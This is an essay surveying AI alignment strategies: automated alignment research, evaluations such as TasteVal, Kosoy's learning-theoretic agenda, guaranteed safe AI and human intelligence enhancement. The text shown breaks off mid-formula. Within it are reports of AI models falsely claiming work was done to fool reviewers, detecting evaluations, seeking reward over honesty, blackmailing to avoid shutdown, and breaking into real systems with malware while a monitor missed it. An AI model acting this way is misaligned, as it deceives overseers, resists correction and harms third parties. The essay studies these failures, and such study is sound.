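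How much people can check depends on the task. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, such as deception and flattery. They built AI researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and assigned each a single failure to reduce. Each AI researcher searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a target model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and tried to raise the safety scores without losing general ability. The best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours. The AI researchers' best methods also worked on a benchmark they had not used and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Giving the AI researchers human ideas to start from did not improve their results.

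Other alignment problems have no such benchmark. For example, researchers trying to find out what a model knows but does not reveal have to judge success themselves, and they may miss an AI's mistakes or sabotage. AI reviewers help only partly. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems writing reports that falsely claimed work had been done and convinced reviewers. This occasionally happened even when the reviewer was told to look for exactly that kind of cheating. Trust in the AI matters less where a computer can check every step, as it can for many of the mathematical proofs that AI systems now produce.

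Compute limits alignment research because experiments need chips that companies can also use to build stronger models or serve customers. Shah and colleagues expect AI to speed up safety and capability research at roughly similar rates at first, because both involve tasks such as writing code and preparing data. They do not know whether this will last. If AI speeds up capability research more, developers would have to invest more in applying it to safety.

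### How well AI systems choose experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) is the best measurement of AI systems' research judgement. It tests "experimental taste", the ability to design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting training data and defending against adversarial prompts, and kept them secret so that no model could have seen them.

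Jaffe and Sherburn separated taste from programming skill by having the model under test describe each experiment in words, while a fixed second model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, and 120 hours overall. Twenty-four human experts, at least two to a task, worked under the same limits with the same programming model. The best human attempt on each task became the standard.

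They scored models by a compute multiplier:

> compute multiplier = compute the expert needed to reach a score ÷ compute the model needed to reach the same score

A model with a multiplier of 2 reaches the same result in half the time on the same hardware. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts'. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3.0 months, compared with every 14 months before then.

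This is good evidence that AI systems can direct experiments when success is easy to score, but weaker evidence about alignment research in general. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tried fell by roughly half, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. Final scores, as opposed to the compute needed to reach them, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a component new to the literature, but neither did the human submissions, so the tasks may not have called for much invention. TasteVal also does not test whether models can choose which problems are worth solving, and a model's research taste does not indicate whether it is honest.

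### Leaked knowledge

In *AI Alignment Metastrategy*, Kosoy makes three objections to the incremental path. One is that each round begins with a discovery about how to make AI more capable. If the discovery spreads, reckless developers can add further advances to it before anyone has aligned systems at the new level. Developers would have to keep it secret until the round was over, or governments would have to restrain everyone else. Kosoy doubts that companies can keep such secrets, because employees move to competitors and a company can seldom prove that someone broke a nondisclosure agreement. Kosoy compares the path to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it.

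The best reply is that holding back achieves little if others are about to make the same discovery. Shah and colleagues note that when one incautious developer races ahead, the others' restraint "may not accomplish very much". A careful developer at the front can at least learn how the newest systems fail, and Anthropic's bumpers proposal includes sharing these lessons with competitors and governments.

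This reply gives a careful company a reason to join a race already under way, but it doesn't explain how the race ends well. A company can complete every round of the loop and still be harmed by a competitor's unaligned system. Shah and colleagues accept this when they compare governance with the technical work and call it "equally if not more important". The objection therefore succeeds against the incremental path on its own, though less clearly when that path is combined with strong security and regulation.

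### Sudden jumps in capability

Kosoy also expects progress to be less smooth than the loop requires. A new design might make existing alignment methods useless, and knowledge of the design might leak while careful developers were still repairing those methods. A large advance might also open a gap between the most capable AI and the most capable aligned AI. If the gap were wide enough to give the unaligned system a decisive advantage, the loop would end.

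Shah and colleagues reply that large jumps are rare in technologies that many people are working to improve. Improving such a technology means solving many smaller problems, and when one is solved, the others still limit progress. AI sometimes improves suddenly at a narrow task, but a single increase in scale almost never takes it from guessing to above 90% accuracy. Their plan can tolerate surprises that are not too large, too frequent or too general.

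This kind of continuity is relative to the compute and research effort that go into AI, and says nothing about the calendar. Shah and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simple growth model. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, *c* a fixed stock of compute and *θ* a constant, and suppose that AI does all the research. Then

*dA/dt = θ c^λ A^(1+λ−β)*

where *λ* measures how much extra research effort helps, and *β* how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. If *λ/β* is greater than 1, growth keeps accelerating even without more chips. Estimates of this ratio are inconclusive. It comes to 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15. In four other fields the central estimates are above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The model exaggerates growth by ignoring the compute that experiments need, and understates it by assuming that nobody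 builds more chips.

The pace of AI progress can change quickly. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their figures from TasteVal into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that taste improves as fast in real laboratories as on their tasks. But if progress did accelerate this way, developers could have very little time for each round, even without a jump in Shah and colleagues' sense. Shah and colleagues propose having AI speed up safety research as well, so their reply to this objection is only as strong as the case for automated alignment research.

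### Measuring alignment

The strongest objection, raised by Kosoy, is that it is unclear how anyone can tell whether an AI is aligned. Kosoy suspects that companies settle for behaviour close enough to their intentions to make a profitable product. A deceptively aligned AI would meet that standard until it had enough power to stop cooperating. Kosoy concludes that before developers can complete even one round, they need tools that can detect any unintended motive in an AI's reasoning. They would also need a way to know that the tools worked.

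*Putting up Bumpers* sets a lower standard than finding every unintended motive. For a model that is not yet much more capable than the auditors, at least one of their methods has to reveal any motive that could lead to irreversible harm. Auditors can test their methods by having colleagues with full knowledge of the audits build a deliberately misaligned model, then trying to detect the misalignment. Failure shows that the audits are inadequate, but success is only indirect evidence of safety, because a model could be misaligned in many other ways.

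Nobody has yet built the comprehensive tools that Kosoy asked for. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of models, have become less ambitious. Google DeepMind's team gave up on fully reverse-engineering models and turned to more practical problems, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic's team has also moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding models. It now concentrates on work likely to help safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring models and investigating misbehaviour, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Auditors therefore still rely heavily on how models behave in tests.

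A model can behave well only because it detects that it is being tested. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* recounts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to have no misalignment in Anthropic's evaluations, but it had detected that it was being evaluated.

Training for capability can make this problem worse. In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever behavior scored well. The model may learn to do what the task's designers want or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards what the designers want.

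Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell whether a model acts on what its grader rewards or on what its developer wants. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and made two copies of each. They trained the first copy on invented news articles and academic papers which implied that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and the second on documents that implied the reverse. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The first copy would break the promise more often than the second if the model acted on what the grader rewarded, and less often if it acted on what OpenAI's leaders wanted.

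| Stage of training | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), also reports the pattern in a task about falsifying records. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models they had trained to please a user, a grader or OpenAI's leaders. The method correctly identified which authority each model favoured in a set of short programming tasks.

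These results support Kosoy's worry about validation. Part of the step that makes a model more capable can also make its good behaviour depend on what it thinks its examiners want. The results do not show that released models behave this way, because the o3 versions had received no safety training. They also do not show deceptive alignment, because the method cannot distinguish a model that cares about approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal.

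### Whether alignment training carries over

Developers cannot train a model on every situation it will meet, so the repair step works only if good behaviour carries over to new situations. The most encouraging evidence comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026). Its main tests put older Claude models in fictional dilemmas where they could pursue a goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

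Kutasov and colleagues first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in dilemmas very similar to those in the test. The rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1%. They then got the same result with a dataset one twenty-eighth the size, in which a human user faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice. This model also did better on a broader automated audit. Models trained on the test-like dilemmas improved on the test but not on separate audit measures.

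When developers align models step by step, training against a failed test can remove the symptom but leave the model misaligned, with the underlying fault now undetectable to them. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the blackmail test. The model rarely blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

Anthropic also trained models on documents about its constitution, a statement of how Claude should behave and why, and on stories about AI characters behaving well. Together these reduced blackmail in one experiment from 65% to 19%, and the benefits of such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of training a model on documents about aligned and misaligned AI tended to disappear after the model learned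 to reason. Neither kind of document made much difference in more realistic tests. The two companies used different documents, models and training, so their findings do not directly contradict each other, but the differing results make it hard to predict when the technique will work.

Lindsey's December 2026 update comes from the same company as *Teaching Claude Why* but is less optimistic. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey studies the models closely, but this is a general judgement without a measured rate. It is compatible with the finding by Kutasov and colleagues that some training carries over well. They don't fully understand why their methods work, and say those methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training rewarded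 cheating.

### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

Claude Mythos 5 caused the most concern. It uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described all this as a simulation. Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

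Anthropic first attributed the incidents mainly to operational mistakes, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. It now says it relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. It found biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies its next action, and a reckless determination to finish the task.

Validation clearly failed here, since Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. This was partly because nobody had tested an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. The diagnosis was also incomplete, because Anthropic could not find a single root cause. The repairs look better. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so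 about 30% of the time. Biased reasoning had also been declining across Anthropic's models before the company began to measure it closely, which suggests that other improvements in training had reduced it. But the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% rate may be a poor guide to what they would do in the real world.

The incidents also cast doubt on how independent the bumpers are. One of Anthropic's monitors, an AI that reads a model's actions and reasoning afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, but flagged about half of them when Anthropic removed the reasoning. The monitor had accepted the same bad argument as the model.

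These incidents show that a developer can audit a model before release and still miss serious misalignment. They do not show deceptive alignment. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no cooperation between models and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. The models were also running without the safeguards used in public releases.

### When humans can no longer check

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models whose work people can still mostly check. Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones. *Returning to ARC* gives one reason why success so far may be a poor guide. Even people who are optimistic about monitoring and similar methods usually expect them to break down once humans cannot recognise malicious behaviour even when somebody points it out.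 Nobody knows how capable AI has to be for that to happen, but different methods may well fail at around the same point, so a developer with six bumpers could lose them all at once.

The reasoning of some newer models is already harder to check. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. *Putting up Bumpers* accepts that its main assumptions will probably start to fail for AI that reasons much better than humans. Anthropic hopes that automated researchers will be good enough by then to find new methods. People would first have to use the old methods to establish that these researchers are aligned.

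## Building a theory of intelligent agents before building powerful AI

Tests show how an AI system behaves only in the situations tested. Predicting what a more capable system will do in new situations requires some explanation of why it behaves as it does. Supporters of the theory-first path want a mathematical explanation before anyone builds such a system.

### Kosoy's procedure step by step

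The conservative metastrategy depends first on restraining other people's capability research. Its main risk, according to *AI Alignment Metastrategy*, is that somebody else builds unaligned transformative AI before a defence is ready. Kosoy thinks partial restraint still helps, because the project itself adds little to the danger. Someone who obtains a theorem usually has to do more work to build a dangerous system from it, whereas a discovery leaked from an incremental developer already advances capability.

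The mathematics comes next, in an order meant to delay dangerous applications. Partly for this reason, Kosoy gives low priority to the theory of deep learning, the method behind today's models, where a breakthrough could make AI much more capable. But the order is hard to keep, because a theory of efficient learning is partly a theory of how to build strong AI, and Kosoy's plan needs much of it before the work on human values can get far. For example, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy's funding request for a small research group called CORAL, lists as a main focus a theory of how learners exploit the way complex things are built from simpler parts. That theory might lead to "alternative competitive algorithms", which would advance AI capabilities.

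In an early, low-risk test of the theory, researchers might check whether a method for inferring goals recovers the known goal of a small program confined to a game. They would attempt more ambitious steps towards an AI defence system only if the method succeeded.

In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, a collection of short posts, Kosoy considers how a single project with an aligned superintelligence should behave if it could not organise a multinational effort. The project would promise not to make anyone predictably regret supporting it or failing to oppose it. It would obey international law, with narrow exceptions, chiefly for preventing a catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear war. For instance, it could sabotage a laboratory about to build an AI that would kill millions, but only if persuasion failed and the authorities could not act in time. One commenter doubted that any single actor could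 gain enough control while keeping to these rules. Kosoy replied that the project would need to be certain in advance only that its AI was aligned. The evidence would be a detailed mathematical theory whose assumptions had held up against experiments and other sciences.

### What the theory would have to deliver

Kosoy sets out the mathematical programme in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) and compares it to cryptography. A cryptographer proves that a protocol is secure under stated assumptions, which anyone who doubts the protocol can examine. The proof does not protect users who violate those assumptions, for example by choosing a password that is easy to guess. Similarly, engineers would have to check that a real AI met the assumptions of its alignment proof.

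The starting point is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable explanation of what it observes, gives simpler explanations more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it. Kosoy names five problems that a better theory has to solve:

1. Real agents have limited time and memory. The efficient learners that theorists know how to build work only in worlds much simpler than ours, where no mistake is irreversible.
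2. A theory should establish what an agent can learn, and how fast, in the world it actually faces. AIXI does well only on average over many imagined worlds.
3. AIXI values only what it observes. People also care about things they never see, such as how many people have malaria.
4. AIXI looks for simple descriptions of its own inputs. Physicists look for simple laws about particles and fields, which would become horribly complicated if rewritten as laws about the light reaching one person's retina.
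5. A theory should identify which systems are agents, and what they want, without being told.

Kosoy's proposed measure of agency could help infer human values from behaviour. Any behaviour maximises some goal, because one can always invent the goal of doing exactly that. The measure therefore scores a system on how well it serves a goal, given some starting beliefs, and subtracts the complexity of the goal and beliefs. An invented goal is about as complicated as the behaviour itself, so it adds almost nothing to the score. If a system scores highly, the goal that best explains its behaviour is a candidate for what it values.

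Kosoy uses such a measure to define an AI as approximately aligned if it approximately maximises the expected value of the user's utility function, calculated with the user's beliefs. A utility function gives every outcome a number for how good it is. Kosoy means that the AI starts from the user's beliefs, so it will make better decisions than the user if it gathers more evidence. An AI with the right goals but very different starting beliefs might come to accept a theory of the world that its user would never have endorsed, and act on it disastrously.

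Kosoy's candidate design, first called PreDCA, then Physicalist Superimitation and now Computational Superimitation, applies these definitions in order. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI finds the agents in that universe and identifies its user as the one in closest causal contact with the AI when it is first switched on. It then infers what the user valued before the AI had any influence, and chooses the policy that best serves those values across all the hypotheses. Using these earlier values avoids giving the AI an incentive to turn the user into someone easier to satisfy. In 2023 Kosoy called the proposal "fairly speculative", and considered the case for a theory of agents much stronger than the case for this design.

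### A result in full: robust bandits

Learning theorists usually assume that the truth is among the hypotheses a learner considers. This assumption fails when the world contains other agents as complex as the learner. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob predicts Alice by simulating her, neither simulation ends. An AI that operates among people and other AIs will rarely have a complete and correct hypothesis about them.

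Kosoy's remedy is to let each hypothesis describe only part of the world. The simplest version extends the "bandit" problem, in which a gambler keeps choosing among slot machines with unknown odds. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) defines a robust bandit problem by a set *X* of choices, called arms, a set *D* of outcomes, a reward function *r* and a set *H* of hypotheses. Each hypothesis *h* gives every arm *x* a credal set *h(x)*, a nonempty, closed and convex set of probability distributions over outcomes. "Convex" means that the set contains every mixture of any two of its distributions. Philosophers have long used sets of probabilities to represent beliefs too vague for a single number (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Imprecise Probabilities*, 2014).

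An adversary first picks the true hypothesis *h\** from *H* without telling the learner. Each of *T* rounds then goes as follows:

1. The learner picks an arm *x*.
2. The adversary picks any distribution in *h\*(x)*.
3. Chance draws an outcome *y* from that distribution, and the learner sees it.
4. The learner receives the reward *r(x, y)*.

The value of an arm is the lowest expected reward that the true hypothesis allows for it, and *V\** is the value of the best arm. The learner's regret is

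*R_T = T × V\* − expected total reward over the T rounds*

The learner succeeds if, whichever hypothesis is true, its regret grows more slowly than *T*, because its average shortfall per round then shrinks towards zero. The adversary represents everything that the hypothesis leaves open, and need not be an enemy.

Suppose a factory orders parts each day from supplier A or supplier B. Under the first of two hypotheses, A's average share of working parts can be anything from 60% to 90%, and B's anything from 50% to 100%. The second hypothesis is the same except that A's share can fall to 30%. The best guarantee is 60% from A if the first hypothesis is true, and 50% from B if the second is. A learner that orders from A and keeps getting 70% never finds out which hypothesis is true, but it doesn't need to, because 70% beats both guarantees. If A's share drops to 35% and stays there, the learner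 can reject the first hypothesis and switch to B.

Kosoy had earlier shown that a learner could keep regret to the order of √*T* in a large class of these problems, but not that a computer could run the learner in a reasonable time. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* listed that as an open question. Kosoy and Pathak have now answered it for one special case. The arms and outcomes are points in two balls, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations connecting the arm to the average outcome. A further condition excludes equations whose solutions barely touch the ball of outcomes. Their learner runs in polynomial time, so the computation required does not grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Its regret is of order √*T* up to logarithmic factors, and no learner can improve on that by more than such factors. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the total regret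 over a million rounds would be about 1,000, or a thousandth of a unit per round.

The learner uses an ellipsoid to record the combinations of arm and average outcome it considers plausible. It plays the arm that would be best if the adversary could do little beyond what it has already done. When results fall well outside the ellipsoid, the learner enlarges it and chooses again. Each such result adds to the learner's loss, but the number of enlargements grows only with the logarithm of *T*.

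Small changes to the problem make it intractable. If the outcomes fill a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in higher dimensions) instead of a ball, the problem becomes NP-hard, so an efficient method for it would also solve thousands of other problems with no known efficient solution. The problem is also NP-hard if the arms fill a general shape with flat faces. In another example, learning is hard even though finding the best arm is easy for anyone who knows the true hypothesis.

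Kosoy and Pathak fairly call the result "a small step" towards alignment. It provides a guarantee for a learner that, like any real AI, does not fully understand its surroundings. But the learner is given its reward function, so it never has to work out what anyone values. Its actions also have no lasting effects, so it can't make an irreversible mistake.

Kosoy also worked on the first problem, limited computation. Theorists would like a method of predicting sequences that runs efficiently, has a proven limit on its mistakes, and becomes nearly perfect on a rich variety of patterns. Deep learning lacks the proof, and the ideal method behind AIXI can't run on any computer. *Stringological sequence prediction I* (Kosoy, 2026) achieves all three goals for highly repetitive sequences. *Stringological sequence prediction III* (Kosoy, 2026) presents a predictor that needs very little time and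 memory on suitable sequences but covers a narrower range of patterns than a slower predictor from the second paper. These sequences follow fixed rules with no randomness, so they are far simpler than ordinary text.

### Guaranteed safe AI and Scientist AI

Two other programmes aim for strong assurances about an AI without first completing a theory of agents. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), proposes using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or at least a proved limit on the probability that it doesn't.

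Engineers could model a power grid from known physics and specify that an AI running it must never let any line carry more than a certain load. They would need a list of outcomes to prevent, but not a theory of what humans value. The approach gets harder as the AI's task broadens. An AI that advises a government affects the world mainly through how people respond, and nobody has a mathematical model of those responses that is good enough for a proof to mean much.

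The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, started a programme on this approach in 2024 and also supported the work by Kosoy and Pathak. The two lines of research have grown closer. In July 2026 Dalrymple published an introduction to imprecise beliefs, the idea behind robust bandits. Imprecise beliefs are useful here because a world model that leaves room for unknowns is easier to defend than one that assigns exact probabilities to everything. Nobody has yet produced such a guarantee for a leading general-purpose model.

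Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and a co-author of the 2024 proposal, would avoid building agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), describes a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One generates theories to explain data, and the other uses them to answer questions, giving probabilities that reflect its uncertainty. The system has no goals of its own and takes no actions. Scientists could use it to speed up research, and developers could use it as a guardrail for agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's next action causes harm, and the action would be blocked if that probability were too high.

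The Scientist AI proposal assumes that training can produce excellent prediction without also producing goals, and that people won't turn the system into an agent, which anyone could do by running it in a loop that acts on its answers. Kosoy wants an agent because the learning-theoretic plan relies on an aligned agent to protect humanity from unaligned ones. A Scientist AI could support such protection, but people or other systems would have to act. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to build a Scientist AI. The strongest public models of late 2026 are agents, so LawZero still has to show that a Scientist AI can compete with systems that companies find more useful.

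### Whether mathematics can capture values and real systems

Kosoy defends formalising human values against the usual objection that people have no utility function because they contradict themselves, change their minds and want incompatible things. Kosoy argues that calling an AI "aligned" or "safe" already assumes that people have values it could serve or betray. Astronomers also successfully use the concept of the sun's centre of mass, which is not perfectly defined because nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. If treating a person as a single agent turns out to be inadequate, Kosoy would extend the model.

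The reply shows that an approximation could be good enough, but not that this one is. The programme's history gives some reason for caution. In 2023 Kosoy conjectured that an ideal agent's behaviour determines its utility function, apart from unimportant differences. The conjecture is false as stated, although a modified version may hold. The framework behind Superimitation also had a strange restriction that would have made an AI ignore a user's wish to prevent certain computations, such as simulations of suffering minds. Kosoy later reported what seems to be a satisfactory solution. The theory had started from convenient mathematics and misrepresented human values, but because it was explicit, Kosoy could see the error and work on it.

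Kosoy accepts that the algorithm engineers build may be only loosely based on the one covered by the proofs. The engineers would then have to argue that the differences don't matter, and that argument would rest on judgement as well as proof.

Taking longer and relying on mathematics are also separate choices, as a commenter on Kosoy's essay objected. The commenter doubted that anyone could "math all the way from atoms to human values". Kosoy's best answer is that experiments alone don't show how far their results extend, and the previous section's evidence on alignment training supports this. But that is a reason to have some theory, not necessarily a complete theory of agents. For instance, the UK AI Security Institute's *Learning Theory* notes that a model can score well in training and "yet act unsafely in a different setting", so the institute wants theorists to explain how training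 shapes a model's behaviour in new settings. Such work could begin with today's models and improve the incremental path. It would also benefit from extra time, so the case for slowing down doesn't depend on Kosoy's mathematics.

### Whether the theory can arrive in time

In 2023, Kosoy was "fairly optimistic" that the agenda would lead to a solution, but much less sure that it would do so in time, with most of the work still ahead. The agenda lists eighteen research directions, many with several parts. The first answer to one part, the computational question about robust bandits, took three years and covers only a special case.

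That pace reflects the size of the effort as much as the difficulty of the mathematics. When Kosoy applied for money to hire a third researcher, the group consisted of Kosoy and Alex Appel and had spent about $400,000 in the past year. The application raised nothing. Kosoy says many of the open problems are ready for other people to work on in parallel. But no plausible amount of hiring would be enough to solve five foundational problems, produce a design and run a series of cautious tests by 2027, when the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher unless someone slows development. The theory-first path therefore needs a long pause in AI development or much faster progress in mathematics.

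The acceleration has begun. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). On 24 November OpenAI released an AI-produced, efficient algorithm for linear programming, the task of finding the best plan under linear constraints. The number of arithmetic steps it needs does not depend on how many digits the numbers have, which solves what the researcher Sophie Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls one of the two big open problems in optimisation. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the decades-old invariant subspace problem by showing that not every operator of a certain kind maps some smaller space into itself,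 as Matemáticas y sus fronteras explains in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026).

AI tools have also changed less famous work. They can now write rigorous proofs from only a high-level sketch, according to the learning theorists Kearns and Roth (2026) in *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research*. *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics* (Burtsev, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that mathematics also has fewer physical bottlenecks than laboratory science, because its "experiments" are cheap, fast and digital. Automated research may therefore help theory more than it helps alignment work that requires training large models.

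Alignment theory has already benefited from AI help. Kosoy and Pathak say they mostly proved the hardness results themselves, along with a weaker learning guarantee in which regret grows as *T*^(2/3). They then gave their notes to GPT-6 Astra, which improved the guarantee to √*T*. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, this lowers the limit on regret from 10,000 to 1,000. The model proved this in a setting from Kosoy's earlier work.

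Mathematicians had stated Erdős's conjecture and the other two famous problems precisely long before any AI solved them. Much of alignment theory has not yet been stated that precisely. In a 2026 forum discussion, *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, one participant judged many of its problems "either ill-defined or too hard to be tractable". One example is how to reason about what would follow if a mathematical truth were false. An agent may need to do this when it considers actions that its own program will never choose. Before anyone can prove a theorem about such reasoning, they must decide what properties it should have, which the participant regards as a philosophical task.

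Faster proofs can still help people find definitions. Kosoy judges a definition partly by the theory built on it, and a researcher who learns in a day that a promising definition leads to a contradiction or an NP-hard problem can try another one sooner. AI can also propose problems. Another participant in the discussion reported that Claude and GPT had generated more than 100 pages of open problems during work on the participant's survey of mathematics for AI safety. A third doubted that even human mathematicians could be directed to the parts of alignment that matter, and a longer list of problems does not identify those parts.

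In guaranteed safe AI, AI mathematicians would help most with the verifier, which is becoming easier to build because its job is to find proofs. People would still have to decide whether the world model leaves out something important and whether the specification forbids the right things. They would also have to judge Kosoy's definition of a user's values, since every theorem about it could be correct even if the definition missed something people care about. The mathematician Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that proofs are only the residue of mathematical work and that its real product is human understanding. That understanding has a practical use in alignment, because somebody has to recognise when a machine no longer meets the assumptions of its proof.

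The new help also comes from the capability research that Kosoy's procedure would have stopped. Theorists could keep using existing models during a pause, but the danger would grow while they waited for better ones.

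## Ways to raise human intelligence, and how long they would take

Supporters of the enhancement path want more capable people working on alignment, whatever tools those people use. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who campaigns for research on human enhancement, sets the most ambitious target in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024). Benson-Tilsen thinks that nobody now alive can work out how to build artificial general intelligence that leads to a good future. Doing so would probably require solving philosophical problems too hard for the present population to solve in the time available, which the overview puts at "some decades".

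The target is therefore many people about seven standard deviations (SD) above the mean in cognitive ability. One SD is 15 points on IQ scales, so this corresponds to an IQ of about 205. If ability follows a normal distribution, roughly one person in a trillion reaches that level, so a world of eight billion people most likely contains none. No IQ test can measure it, because nobody could assemble enough people to calibrate the test. The figure is a rough indication of how far the target lies beyond the most able people alive.

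Benson-Tilsen treats IQ as a very imperfect proxy for what matters, which includes creativity, wisdom and good judgement, but researchers can measure IQ, so it is the easiest part to raise. The target stops at seven standard deviations because any change to the process that produces human beings carries risks, and going further would add to them.

### Algernon's law

Benson-Tilsen uses "Algernon's law" to explain why evolution has not already produced such people if intelligence is so useful. The law is named after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose artificially raised intelligence does not last. It states that if human evolution could have made some change to the brain but didn't, the change is neutral or harmful overall for passing on one's genes. If so, a change that raises intelligence must either have some other drawback or be one that evolution could not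 have made.

Natural selection is a good reason to distrust easy ways to raise intelligence. Suppose a pill made healthy people much cleverer by raising the level of a substance their bodies already produce. Ancestors who naturally produced more of it should have left more descendants, and the trait should have spread, unless the extra amount also harmed them.

The law has several exceptions. Some drawbacks hardly matter now. A brain that burned more energy was a liability in a famine, but most people in rich countries can eat more. People may also accept a drawback that evolution would select against, such as having fewer children. Engineers can use metal, radio and electric power, none of which were available to evolution. Evolution may even have selected against intelligence beyond some point, for reasons that no longer apply.

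The genetic methods depend on stronger selection than occurs in nature. Natural selection removes slightly harmful mutations slowly, while every generation adds new ones. It also acts on everything that affects reproduction, from immunity to hip width. In a laboratory, researchers can select much more strongly for one trait and combine favourable variants that are now scattered among millions of people.

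### Choosing among embryos

Of the genetic methods, only embryo selection is on sale. In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body. A laboratory can read DNA from a few cells of each embryo before the parents choose which one to implant. To compare the embryos' expected intelligence, the laboratory calculates a polygenic score for each, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants.

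Researchers estimate those effects by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. *The Genetics of Intelligence* (2025), a review, reports that each location in the genome accounts for less than 0.02% of the differences in intelligence, and that the best published scores, which add up these effects, account for 7–10%. In King's College London's *Charting child development using adult polygenic scores*, a combined score accounted for about 12% by early adulthood.

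Benson-Tilsen also relies on a figure of 12%, but the evidence for that score is thin. The PGS Catalog's *Polygenic Score (PGS) ID* (2023) lists a test on only 916 people. The statistical model in that test included a second genetic score, so some of the 12% may come from the second score.

Taking 12% as a working figure, the score's correlation with IQ is √0.12, or about 0.35. The expected gain from implanting the highest-scoring embryo is

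*gain in IQ points = r × √½ × i × 15*

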